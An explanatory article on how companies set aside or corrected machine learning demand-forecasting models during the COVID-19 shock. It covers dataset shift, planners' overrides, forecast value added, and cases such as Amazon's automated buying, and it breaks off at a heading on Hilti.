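# How firms fell back from machine learning models to human judgment in the COVID-19 shock

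## How business prediction models work and what it means to revert from them

Many companies, banks and hospitals use models, which are software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict or decide. A model might estimate how many units of a product customers will buy next week, whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or whether a patient is about to become dangerously ill. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic and its lockdowns changed what people bought, how they travelled and why they went to hospital, sometimes within days, and models trained on data from earlier years began to produce wrong estimates. Some organizations set their models aside, wholly or in part, and let people or simple rules decide, while others repaired their models and kept using them.

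### From past records to an order, a price or an alert

A firm builds a prediction model from a table of past cases. Each row holds inputs, which the firm knew at the time, and an outcome, which it learned later. In a demand forecast, a row might cover one product in one week. The inputs might be the price, the season, any promotion and the previous weeks' sales, and the outcome is the number of units sold. For a loan, the inputs might be income, debts and payment history, and the outcome is whether the borrower repaid. A training program searches for a formula that turns the inputs into numbers close to the recorded outcomes. Engineers then test the formula on rows they held back from training, and if the errors are small enough, they use it to predict the outcomes of new cases.

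Some business prediction systems use plain statistics rather than machine learning. One example is an average of recent sales, where a person chose the formula and the computer only fills in the numbers. Such systems are not obviously safer in a shock, since they also project the past forward. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a Bank of England article on British banks, notes that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers put off payments) forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine learning ones.

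A forecast or score has no effect until a rule turns it into an action. A stock system may take a forecast of 100 units, add a safety margin of 20, subtract the 50 already in the warehouse and order 70. A lender compares a credit score with a cut-off. A hospital system sends an alert when a patient's risk score passes a set level, and an airline limits sales of cheap seats when it expects many late bookings. In many firms, employees called planners review some of the demand forecasts and may change them before the firm orders or makes goods. If nobody reviews a forecast, any error in it carries over into the order.

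Most refitting of models follows a schedule. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed machine learning engineers and found that some refitted their models every hour and others every few months. None described a scientific way of choosing the interval, and one called it "finger to the wind". The engineers also complained that outcomes arrive late. One said that feedback always lagged by at least two weeks, so a model could be wrong for that long before anyone knew. Automatic checks on the incoming data can give an earlier warning, but they raise many false alarms. One engineer estimated that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

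### Dataset shift

A model is useful only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Dataset shift is a change in the world that makes new data differ from the data a model learned from, so that its predictions get worse. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a difference in the joint distribution P(y, x), meaning how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs, between the training data and the data the model is used on. Since P(y, x) = P(y|x) × P(x), the change can come from the inputs, P(x), or from the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x).

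Shoppers' searches in early 2020 are a fairly clear example of changed inputs. Heaven (2020), in *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* for MIT Technology Review, reports that pandemic goods filled Amazon's ten most frequent search terms in several countries in less than a week at the end of February. By mid-April the list included toilet paper, face masks and disinfectant wipes. People who searched for "face mask" still wanted one, and most bought the best-selling pack, so the link between search and purchase held. But a model of that link had few past examples involving masks to learn from.

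Ordinary business records from before and during the pandemic can differ almost completely. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared sales transactions from the two periods and found no values in common for six of seven item-level inputs, including the product and the buyer. The pandemic probably does not explain all of this difference, since firms take on new products and customers in any year.

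In France, the relation between electricity demand and its usual predictors changed during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied a generalized additive model, a flexible kind of regression that adds up a separate learned curve for each input. Its inputs included the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier, and it was trained on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average forecast error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. With offices and shops shut, demand on a mild Tuesday in late March followed the curve of a Saturday, even though the calendar and temperature inputs were those of a normal mild Tuesday. Including the previous day's demand did not fix the problem,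 because the model had also learned how much demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday, and during lockdown it rose much less.

Electricity demand changed in similar ways in other countries. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2020* (2020) reported that weather-corrected daily demand fell by 15% or more under full lockdown in France, India, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. It also found that weekday demand in some regions resembled that of a Sunday.

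Moreno-Torres and colleagues called a change in the relation between inputs and outcome the hardest form of shift that researchers had tackled, and thought cases where the inputs change too were impossible to solve at the time. Spring 2020 produced many such cases. Bholat and colleagues say that the pandemic brought both changed inputs ("data drift") and changed relations ("concept drift") to banking. Business data may be especially exposed to changed relations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) argues that they are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that matter. The French model, for example, had no column for whether the offices were open.

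### A moving average meets a jump in demand

An eight-week moving average, a simple statistical method, shows how slowly a forecast can adjust to a change in demand. It forecasts next week's sales as the mean of the last eight weeks' sales. If sales have been steady at 100 units a week and demand jumps to 300, the forecast after one week is (7 × 100 + 300) / 8 = 125. It rises by 25 with each further week and reaches 300 only after eight weeks. If demand then drops to 80, the forecast after one week at 80 is still (7 × 300 + 80) / 8 = 272.5.

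Now suppose a planner sees the first week's sales, types in 300 and never takes the entry out again.

| Week | Actual demand | Moving average | Planner's entry, left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 125 | 300 |
| 8 | 300 | 275 | 300 |
| 9 | 80 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 80 | 272.5 | 300 |
| 16 | 80 | 107.5 | 300 |
| 17 | 80 | 80 | 300 |

During the jump, the planner does far better. The moving average falls short by 900 units over the eight weeks, equal to three weeks of the new demand, while the planner misses only the 200 units of week 1. After the drop, the planner's entry is wrong by 220 units every week, while the moving average's error gradually shrinks. Over all sixteen weeks, the average misses by 1,890 units and the planner by 1,960, so the planner has lost the whole gain from acting quickly. A planner who had typed in 80 after seeing week 9 would have missed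 by only 420. Most of the benefit comes from going back to update the entry, which takes attention more than forecasting skill.

### Ways to revert, from a single change to fully manual work

The fallback is the person, simple rule or simpler model that makes the decision when the main model does not. Firms can reduce the main model's role slightly or eliminate it.

The planner who typed in 300 made an override. In an override, a person changes or replaces a single output of a model that keeps running. It is the smallest step away from a model because every other forecast is used unchanged. *Judgmental adjustments*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, justifies overrides on the usual grounds that people may know of recent events that the data do not yet reflect.

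A firm that tightens its threshold leaves each score unchanged but acts only on the scores it trusts most. For example, a lender that used to accept applicants at 620 now requires 680. One company in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* did something similar when it kept scoring customers as before and added an extra risk factor on top.

When a firm freezes a model, it stops updating the model with new data but keeps using its output. This makes sense if the disruption is temporary. If demand in the example had jumped to 300 for only one week and then returned to 100, the moving average would have been 125 for the next eight weeks, and the firm would have over-ordered by 200 units in total. A forecast frozen at 100 would have been correct for those eight weeks. Freezing is a mistake if the change lasts. The French electricity model was in effect frozen because its curves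 were fixed as of August 2019, and it kept predicting too much demand.

A firm can go further and replace the model with a simpler rule. Managers told MIT Sloan Management Review that they had fallen back on moving averages, or on asking what they had shipped the day before. Some firms prepare a substitute in advance. Engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of Shankar and Garcia's study, kept an old or simple version of a model to switch to when the main one failed. One accepted that this meant running a less profitable model and having to "cut the losses". Like the planner's entry, a rule can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. One engineer thought it too risky to remove old filters even after the model behind them had improved.

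A simple rule can be less accurate than the broken model it replaces. For the lockdown, Obst and colleagues tried forecasting every day as if it were a Saturday. The rule's error was 6.09% in the first month, compared with 4.83% for the existing model, and 8.40% in the weeks after that. The rule did help when combined with other methods, because its forecasts were too low and theirs were too high. Adding it to a weighted average of a dozen forecasts cut the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

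A pause means switching off a model's output so that it no longer affects decisions. A firm that replaces its model entirely with a simple rule has also paused it, so the steps overlap, but the reversion goes further when nothing automatic takes over. If a hospital pauses an alert, there may be no simpler alert to replace it, and nurses and doctors then have to notice the sick patient themselves. The furthest step is fully manual work, in which people make every decision from the underlying information, with no score or forecast to start from. This is difficult when there are many decisions to make. At two minutes per product, a weekly forecast for 10,000 products takes more than 330 hours, which is full-time work for about eight people.

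### Why firms could not simply retrain

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer or different data. It is not a way of reverting, because the firm still uses the model for the same task and only the formula changes. Overrides and tighter thresholds leave the formula unchanged, and a freeze rules out retraining while it lasts. Firms can use a simpler rule, a pause or manual work to keep the model from affecting decisions while engineers retrain it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, likewise lists temporary deactivation and retraining as separate remedies after an unexpected event, with the choice depending on the cause of the problem.

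Firms have reason to consider alternatives to retraining a model because retraining takes time. When the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, firms cannot learn the new relation from old data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that a system can cope with such a change only through another round of learning, possibly from new examples with known outcomes. Firms have hardly any such examples in the first weeks of a shock.

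Obst and colleagues thought it unwise to fit a new model from scratch on so few lockdown days, so they adjusted the old one day by day as new demand figures came in. One version shifted all the model's coefficients toward the recent data and brought the first month's error down to 2.78%. Another kept the learned curves and only rescaled their contributions, which gave an error of 2.73% in the first month and 1.62% in the following weeks, not far from normal. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Applying the change in Italian demand to the French model cut the typical error on the first two days by about a third, before France had any lockdown data of its own. They did this work afterwards, using recorded temperatures where a real forecaster would have had only predicted ones, so the results somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would have been in use.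 At the time, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

Retraining is also easier for electricity forecasts because the true demand is known almost at once. A lender may wait months to learn which of its new borrowers will default, and until then it doesn't have the outcomes it needs to retrain its model.

### How to judge a reversal

The main questions about any organization that pulled back from a model in 2020 are what replaced the model, how well the replacement worked, and whether the people doing the work still had the skills and tools for it.

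A firm that says "we went manual" may mean that a planner changed forty forecasts out of ten thousand, or that it used a spreadsheet average that no one touched, so outsiders can easily misjudge what replaced the model. It is harder to judge how well the replacement worked, because the fair comparison is with what the model would have done over the same weeks. Engineers can make this comparison using what *Operationalizing Machine Learning* describes as a shadow stage, in which the model keeps making predictions that nobody sees and the firm later compares them with events. This doesn't work for products such as recommendations, where the outcome depends on people seeing the prediction. A firm that switched its model off altogether has no record of such predictions.

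An organization has fallback capability if it has the staff, skills, tools and data to run its fallback at the required scale. People who have not made a forecast or judged a loan unaided for years may have lost the skill, and staff who leave take knowledge with them. Shankar and Garcia found that when an engineer who had set the data checks by hand left the team, the next engineer had trouble working out what the checks were for.

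## Retailers and manufacturers that put demand models on hold

In spring 2020, clothing sales collapsed and toilet paper sales soared, so forecasts based on earlier years were too high for some products and too low for others. The fullest account of how companies responded is an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, based on interviews with data science and analytics directors about what had happened to their models. The article doesn't give the number of interviews. It is fairly good evidence of what firms did but weak evidence of how well it worked, because the directors were describing their own departments and the article includes no measure of whether forecasts or stock levels improved.

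### A retreat to plain reporting

Every manager interviewed said that their firm had moved almost at once from prediction to descriptive analytics, meaning reports and charts of what has already happened. This was true whether the firm's sales had jumped or vanished. A manager at a global consumer goods company said that nobody was worried about detailed forecasts any more, and that staff were only "trying to get the shapes of the distributions right".

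At 84.51°, a marketing analytics company owned by the supermarket group Kroger, whole teams of analysts switched to rapid reporting. Dan Rogers, its director of data science and operations research, said they did much the same analysis as before but faster, so a monthly or quarterly report might now be due every week or even every day. His teams also tried to separate the pandemic's effect on sales from other effects, which he thought could later turn into forecasting. These reports did not forecast demand, so someone still had to decide how much to order. Rogers did not say who did that at Kroger.

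Ford executives lost interest in the usual reports and asked specific questions instead, such as how long rail delays were at the Mexican port of Veracruz. The company's analysts also looked outside Ford for signs of demand, using trip data from connected cars, air pollution levels and car-related internet searches. Craig Brabec, who ran Ford's data and analytics group, conceded that some of these measures might not predict car sales but thought they at least moved in parallel with them. Such measures can be useful for showing that the market is reopening now, but not for deciding how many cars a factory should build for next month.

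### Moving averages and eight weeks of zeros

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, firms put their machine learning demand models on hold and based orders on the previous day's shipments or a moving average, while watching sales for new patterns. One manager joked that the firm's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well".

A moving average also forecasts poorly after a store closure. Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product each week, closes for eight weeks, and reopens to a steady demand of 80 a week. An eight-week average forecasts 0 for the first week back, 10 for the second and 20 for the third, and doesn't reach 80 until the ninth. By then its forecasts have fallen short by a total of 360 units, or four and a half weeks of sales. A firm that uses last week's sales as its forecast falls short by only 80 units, all in the first week.

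Using the last shipment figure as the forecast also fails when stock runs out, because shipments then understate demand. If customers want 300 units and the warehouse has 120, the firm ships 120 and forecasts 120 for the next period. It will miss the other 180 unless someone checks the unfilled orders.

The forecast depends heavily on how someone interprets the zeros, which show that the shop was closed but not what customers wanted. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review advised firms to consider deleting such data or replacing it with values estimated from earlier sales. If an analyst who knows the shop was closed replaces the eight zeros in the example with 100s, the same moving average starts at 100, drifts down to 80, and overshoots by only 90 units in total over the eight weeks.

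"Human judgment" is a loose name for this fallback. People picked the formula, and the careful ones cleaned the data, but forecasting from a moving average or yesterday's shipments didn't require anyone to judge demand for each product, so firms could do it quickly for thousands of products.

### Models left running under closer watch

A model on hold could still be running. According to the interviews, many companies also let their automated machine learning models run so that data scientists could see how the models adapted to the strange data. If nobody used the forecasts, this resembled the shadow stage that some engineers use to test a model. If the forecasts still fed into orders, it was ordinary use with more checking. It is unclear from the interviews which was more common.

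The apparel maker Hanesbrands had more than 100,000 machine learning models for product demand. Lydia Hassell, who oversaw them, relied on exception reports, which list the models whose results look unusual. Her team normally ran these reports once a month but began running them weekly or more often. If a report lists one model in a hundred, staff have about 1,000 to check instead of 100,000. But exception reports are meant to pick out a few odd products, so when demand for most products is unusual at once, the list presumably becomes too long to work through. Hassell also immediately began using the reports to update and test new models for forecasting into 2021, so Hanesbrands was repairing its models more than replacing them.

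Once the data team at a consumer goods company understood the pandemic better, it began using models it had already built for hurricanes as a substitute. This makes some sense, since people stock up before a hurricane and shops close during one. But hurricanes usually affect one region for a short time, and the manager gave no figures on how well the models did.

MIT Sloan Management Review recommended that other firms build similar collections of specialized models and test their existing models on extreme inputs, such as zero demand or a tenfold increase. Testing with zero demand would probably have revealed the problem with closed shops in advance. A collection of shock models is less certain to help, because the next shock may be different. For example, the US tariff increases of 2025 raised costs and gave customers a reason to buy early, and neither a hurricane model nor a lockdown model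 obviously fits that situation. The 2020 interviews are also a poor guide to whether planners would set their models aside in a shock that works mainly through prices.

### People who questioned the software's orders

Some firms kept using their models and had people correct the output. Heaven, who described the sudden change in Amazon searches, also reported on a company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India. Bulk orders broke the forecasts in its automated inventory system, and the company needed outside help to fix the system. Rajeev Sharma of the consultancy Pactera Edge said the system "was never trained on a spike like this". Futurism's retelling mentions an online retailer whose AI was ordering stock that no longer matched sales. This may be a loose description of the same company.

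Heaven traced many such problems to firms that had bought machine learning systems without the in-house knowledge to maintain them. Without that knowledge, the condiment supplier could neither trust its system nor repair it alone. Sharma sells this kind of help, so he had some reason to stress the need for it, but the firm's request for help is a sign that it lacked the skills.

Walmart's software normally recommends how much of a product to order, based on stock levels, past purchases and discounts. An unnamed supply chain manager there said in The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work* that the recommendations had begun to change more often and that staff were looking at them more often. The article does not mention Walmart pausing anything. Anna Nagurney, a supply chain researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued in the same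 article that firms could keep using such models if they changed the input data. David Simchi-Levi of MIT agreed that forecasting could continue but expected it to be less accurate.

The clearest case of a person beating a forecast came from Joel Beal, a co-founder of the consumer goods analytics company Alloy. One of Alloy's clients saw sales of its product at a large retailer rise by 40% in March 2020, and the retailer then placed a huge order for April. The client knew that demand had already fallen back and told the retailer to buy less, which it was able to do. This can fairly be called human judgment, because the supplier's staff had seen the fall and the retailer's orders did not yet reflect it. Beal said his company was seeing the same problem "over and over". He thought firms would have to rely more on planners who look at a forecast and ask, "do I believe this?" One good correction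 is weak evidence of how often planners' overrides make forecasts more accurate, and Beal has a commercial interest in the subject because his company helps firms analyze demand.

The clothing retailer Stitch Fix already relied on human judgment before the pandemic. Its software recommends clothes to thousands of stylists, who decide what to send each customer. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, and that the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes better because the algorithms had fallen behind. Tatsiana Maskalevich, the company's director of data science, credited the stylists with keeping customers. She was praising her own company's method and offered no comparison, but the stylists at least had practice, because they had been making the same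 decision every day before the pandemic.

The trouble with ordering models lasted beyond the spring. In September, Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* (2020) quoted Eric Bradlow, who teaches retail analytics at Wharton, asking how predictive grocers' models would be in another wave of panic buying. The outlet answered, "Not so predictive." Unilever, by contrast, was moving away from a method much like the one other firms were falling back on. The consumer goods company had traditionally restocked through planners or simple rules, but TechTarget reported that it was now using AI to take account of current ordering patterns.

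### Amazon's automated buying

Amazon had removed people from buying decisions well before 2020. Its vendor managers used to work out how much of a product each warehouse needed, negotiate the price and place the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, dates the change to 2012, when senior leaders began to ask whether software could do this work. Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, said textbook methods worked on perhaps 1,000 products, but the company had 20 million to forecast. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's human buyers. At first, vendor managers saw the predictions as advice. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set targets for the share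 of decisions that software should make alone.

For a while, Amazon's vendor managers could easily override the software. If a brand was about to advertise a product heavily, a manager could raise the order. According to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides and required staff to justify them, and the push to automate made people reluctant to try. Some changes needed a senior manager's approval, according to TheWrap. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model". She told Kantrowitz that deciding what to order, which she considered a buyer's job, was "slowly getting taken away".

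By mid-March 2020, Amazon's customers were ordering more while fewer of its warehouse workers were turning up. The New York Times' *Bezos Takes Back the Wheel at Amazon* (2020) reports that chief executive Jeff Bezos, who had left daily management to his deputies for years, began holding daily calls that dealt partly with inventory. He and other executives approved plans to stop accepting low-priority goods into warehouses and to delay shipments of other items. Bezos also helped choose which website features to remove, including the popular page of daily deals, so that customers would buy less.

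Starting in the first week of March, Amazon ordered up to three times the normal amount of feminine care products from the Italian company Corman, according to ProPublica's *The Amazon Lockdown*. It temporarily stopped ordering the card game Exploding Kittens, which went out of stock as a result. The larger orders to Corman could have come from software reacting to sales or from staff raising the numbers, and ProPublica's reporting does not show which.

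The executives were mostly setting priorities rather than forecasting. Software can estimate the range of demand, but someone has to decide that running out of diapers now matters far more than running out of a card game. Any ordering system has to weigh the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. In the standard textbook rule, if each missing unit costs *c*ᵤ and each leftover unit costs *c*ₒ, the firm should stock enough to cover demand with probability *c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ). If a missing unit costs four times as much as a leftover one, the firm should stock enough to cover demand with 80% probability. If it costs nineteen times as much, the figure rises to 95%. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* describes forecasts trained on a similar principle, with different penalties for predicting too much and too little.

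According to Amazon's later account, its scientists and engineers then built such priorities into the inventory software, so that it favored goods customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over those that could wait, such as a camera lens. They also expanded their use of a tool for rationing warehouse capacity. Before the pandemic, staff had used it in about two countries for eight weeks a year; now they ran it all year in about a dozen. To make that possible, they started each run from past data instead of from scratch and simulated less than 5% of the stock at a time.

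Heaven describes what may have been a similar adjustment to Amazon's search results. The company normally favors sellers who use its warehouses, but Rael Cline, whose firm Nozzle advises Amazon sellers on advertising, noticed that sellers who made their own deliveries now seemed to rank higher. Cline, an outsider, inferred the change from the results.

Alicia Boler Davis, a senior Amazon executive, said in Northwestern Engineering's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021) that she "couldn't imagine" the pandemic without machine learning, because so many things were changing at once. That is plausible given how many products Amazon sells, but she was judging her own company's system. The software did not predict the shock, and a leader of Amazon's forecasting conceded in *How Amazon Is Reinventing Forecasting with Machine Learning* that the company could never have anticipated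 the jump in toilet paper sales, which reached 213%.

None of these accounts describes vendor managers taking ordering back. Kantrowitz, reporting for TheWrap, found on LinkedIn that many of them had moved to other jobs at Amazon, so the company probably kept some of their knowledge. But they no longer handled ordering, and it is doubtful that they could have resumed it for millions of products after several years of being discouraged from overriding the system. In 2020, the people who knew the system were the ones who had built it. According to Amazon Science, the forecasting team grew from ten people, none of them scientists, to nearly 200.

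The people who built the forecasting software still needed some of a buyer's common sense. Herbrich once found that Amazon's software was forecasting white socks badly. Someone who didn't know how socks sell might have accepted the forecast, but he expected white socks to be easy to forecast and ordered a review. It found 58,000 color categories in the data, many of them misspellings or variants of the same color.

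Amazon kept pursuing automation afterwards. Its supply chain executives were still giving talks on "hands-off-the-wheel automation" after the first years of the pandemic, according to Amazon Science's *re:MARS revisited*.

### Who did the work

In most of these firms, the people who responded were data staff or managers. Few were buyers or planners who set quantities by hand.

| Firm | Who responded | What determined the quantities |
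|---|---|---|
| 84.51° (Kroger) | Data scientists and analysts | Unclear, since their output was reports |
| Hanesbrands | Model overseers | Unclear, though the models kept running |
| Ford | Analysts | Unclear, since their output was custom analyses |
| Indian condiment supplier | Outside consultants | An automated system in need of repair |
| Walmart | Supply chain managers | Software recommendations, with more frequent checks |
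| Alloy's client | The supplier's own staff | A person's correction to the retailer's order |
| Stitch Fix | Stylists | A person's choice for each customer |
| Amazon | Executives, scientists and engineers | Mostly software, under executives' priorities |

Part of this pattern may come from who the interviewers talked to. MIT Sloan Management Review approached directors of data science and analytics, who described what their own teams did. Planners at the same companies may have changed thousands of orders by hand that spring without the data directors knowing about it or thinking it worth mentioning.

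## Whether planners' changes made forecasts more accurate

A person correctly overruled a forecast when Alloy's client talked a retailer out of its huge April order. But one case doesn't show whether a firm's planners usually make forecasts more accurate. To find out, someone has to keep both the system's forecast and the planner's, and compare each with what customers bought.

### Forecast value added

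The usual measure is forecast value added, which is the error of the system's forecast minus the error after the planner's change:

value added = |demand − system's forecast| − |demand − planner's forecast|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a miss counts, not its direction. A positive result means the planner's change made the forecast more accurate.

Suppose demand for a product jumps to 240 units while the model forecasts 125 and the planner enters 300. Some weeks later, demand falls to 90. By then the model's forecast has risen and come back down to 140, but the planner has kept the forecast at 300.

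| Demand | Model's forecast | Planner's forecast | Model's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 125 | 300 | 115 | 60 | +55 |
| 90 | 140 | 300 | 50 | 210 | −160 |

The planner's override made the forecasts worse by 105 units over the two weeks, even though it improved the first week's forecast.

Some companies use the same term for a different comparison. E2open, which sells supply chain software, compares a company's finished forecast with a naive forecast, a seasonally adjusted moving average. In a worked example in the *2018 Forecasting and Inventory Benchmark Study* (2018), the naive forecast has an error of 35% and the finished forecast 32%, so planning has removed roughly a tenth of the error. This measure combines the effects of the software, the planners and their meetings. If the software alone had reduced the error to 30% and the planners had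 then raised it to 32%, the measure would still be positive.

### Overrides in ordinary times

Most of the evidence on planners' changes comes from ordinary trading. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software produced the first forecast and planners then adjusted it, supposedly to allow for exceptional events. In three of the four companies the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

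Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. Raising a forecast was again more likely to make it worse, while lowering it typically helped, especially when the cut was large. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that had little to do with future demand.

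According to Fildes and Goodwin, one cue that prompts planners to adjust a forecast is a large error in the previous one. In a normal year that error is mostly chance, and adjusting for it adds noise. After a real change in demand, though, the error may be the best information available, so a habit that usually reduces accuracy could have improved it in March 2020.

*Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons* covers more than 307,200 changes to forecasts in eight business cases. As the date of sale came closer, planners made more changes, and the changes became larger and more often upward. Both early and late changes could make the final forecast worse.

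Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment with machine learning forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved the forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. At face value, this counts against overriding models in spring 2020, an extreme case of short horizons and high uncertainty. The result may not apply there, though, because a model can learn to handle ordinary uncertainty from its training data, and very few firms had past lockdowns in their data.

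All of these studies measure accuracy, but a less accurate forecast can make more money. For example, if demand is 100 units, a system forecast of 92 is off by 8 and a planner's forecast of 112 is off by 12. If each missing unit costs $4 and each leftover unit costs $1, the system's error costs $32 and the planner's costs $12.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, published in *Management Science*, describes an experiment that measured profit directly at a chain of spare parts shops. Merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. This is the best evidence that people's changes can be worth making, because the experiment compared them with what the system would have earned without them. It does not show that merchants could have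 done without the algorithm.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests a similar division of labor, based on an earlier experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at an auto parts retailer. Buyers might choose which products to carry, since they know things about the market that aren't in the data, and the algorithm would then divide the stock among the stores.

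### Why large cuts help more than small increases

A change improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original miss. If the forecast is 125 units and demand is 240, the miss is 115, so any increase below 230 helps, even if it overshoots demand. If the forecast is 140 and demand is 90, any increase makes the forecast worse.

Suppose a planner knows nothing that the system doesn't. The forecast is 100, and demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so the average error is 20. If the planner adds 5 on a hunch, the error becomes 15 or 25. The average is still 20, and the change makes the forecast worse half the time. If the planner adds 40, the error becomes 20 or 60, and the average doubles to 40.

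Large changes made without information make forecasts much less accurate. Large changes tended to help on average in the four companies, so planners there must usually have known something relevant when they made them, such as the loss of a big customer. Many small changes are probably tinkering. The pooled data, however, provide only weak evidence that planners used extra information well. Perhaps the well-informed changes were too few to show up clearly among the rest.

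Cuts also have the advantage of being limited in size, since a forecast of 100 can be cut by at most 100 but raised by any amount. The larger reason is probably optimism. Fildes and colleagues saw a general bias toward optimism in the four companies, and optimistic people will raise a forecast on weak evidence but want a good reason to lower one. Sales staff also have their own motive to keep estimates high. Harvard Business Review's *Predicting Consumer Demand in an Unpredictable World* (2020), written by consultants to consumer goods companies, describes field representatives who do this because they dread hearing complaints about missing stock when they visit shops.

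In laboratory experiments reported in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021), participants tended to react to overly optimistic statements about a product. When software helped them break the information into parts and weigh each one, they made fewer and smaller changes and forecast better. Sroginis also studied planners at a UK retailer who added special events to the forecasting model itself. They could identify events that mattered, but they added events inconsistently and too often.

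If these patterns held in spring 2020, the safest override was a deep cut to forecasts for goods whose shops had just closed. Raising forecasts for goods that people were hoarding was riskier because, although an increase was right at first, planners had to guess its size and reverse it in time.

### Forecast errors in 2020

E2open published some of the most detailed figures on forecast errors during the pandemic, and it sells the software that performs best in them. The figures come from companies' operating records, though, and E2open (2019) contrasts its benchmark with reports based on surveys and anecdotes.

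E2open's *Blueprint for Managing Supply Chain Disruptions of Any Size* (2021) covers the North American business of global manufacturers of essential goods from January to August 2020. When panic buying began in March, weekly forecast error rose to almost 45% above its earlier level. By about early April it had settled at nearly 30% above that level, where it stayed through the summer. E2open had put average weekly planning error at about 49% in the five years to 2017. If error was similar just before the panic buying, these relative increases mean it peaked at about 71% and settled at about 64%.

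A broader study by E2open (2021) covers more than $200 billion of fast-moving consumer goods. Planning error rose by more than 20%, and companies lost half the value that planning had added. If E2open still defined that value as it did in 2018, by comparison with a seasonal moving average, the finished forecasts remained more accurate than that average. This is evidence against suspending models and using a simple average, as some firms did, although demand was easier to forecast for a food manufacturer with steady orders than for a clothing chain with no sales.

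Some of the error attributed to planners may also have come from shortages. E2open calls an error extreme when the forecast is more than double or less than half of shipments, and extreme error rose by more than 33%. But manufacturers could not ship everything customers ordered, and service levels fell from 99% to a low of 83%. At that low, if a planner correctly forecast orders for 200 units, only 166 would have shipped, and the other 34 would count as forecast error.

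According to E2open, its AI demand-sensing product, which predicts near-term orders from current data, cut forecast error by 32% during the pandemic. The *Blueprint* reports cuts of 30% during the panic buying and 37% in the recovery. E2open had claimed 36% before the pandemic, and E2open (2024) claims a third for the pandemic as a whole. If these numbers are right, they count against turning AI off, which E2open says some other vendors advised their clients to do.

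Because the planners' error rose in the shock, a steady percentage cut means that the software's error rose too. If the planners' normal error is set at 1, a 36% cut puts the software's normal error at 0.64. At the March peak, the planners' error was about 1.45. If the average cut of 30% held that week, the software's error was about 1.02, more than half above its normal level and about the same as the planners' error in normal times.

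The comparison is also partly between older and fresher data, not just between people and a machine. As E2open describes it, demand sensing forecasts each day's demand a few weeks ahead and updates daily from open orders, recent shipments and stock levels. Traditional planning relies mainly on sales at the same time in past years and produces weekly or monthly forecasts. Much of the product's lead may come from this difference, and a planner who saw the open orders every morning might have closed part of the gap.

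Error grew most among products that few planners have time to review. E2open found that planning error rose by 21 percentage points for slow-moving items and 11 points for the best sellers between 2019 and 2023. Slow movers made up 85% of items, but the top tenth of items brought in 75% of sales, so a planner with limited time would sensibly have focused on the top tenth.

In a benchmark from the Institute of Business Forecasting, a professional body for forecasters, Jain compares forecast errors from 2020–2022 with those from 2017–2019, for all industries together and separately for consumer goods and for food and beverages. This comparison can show how much harder forecasting became, but judging whether overrides helped would also require the system's forecasts from before planners changed them.

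### Hilti's weekly planning

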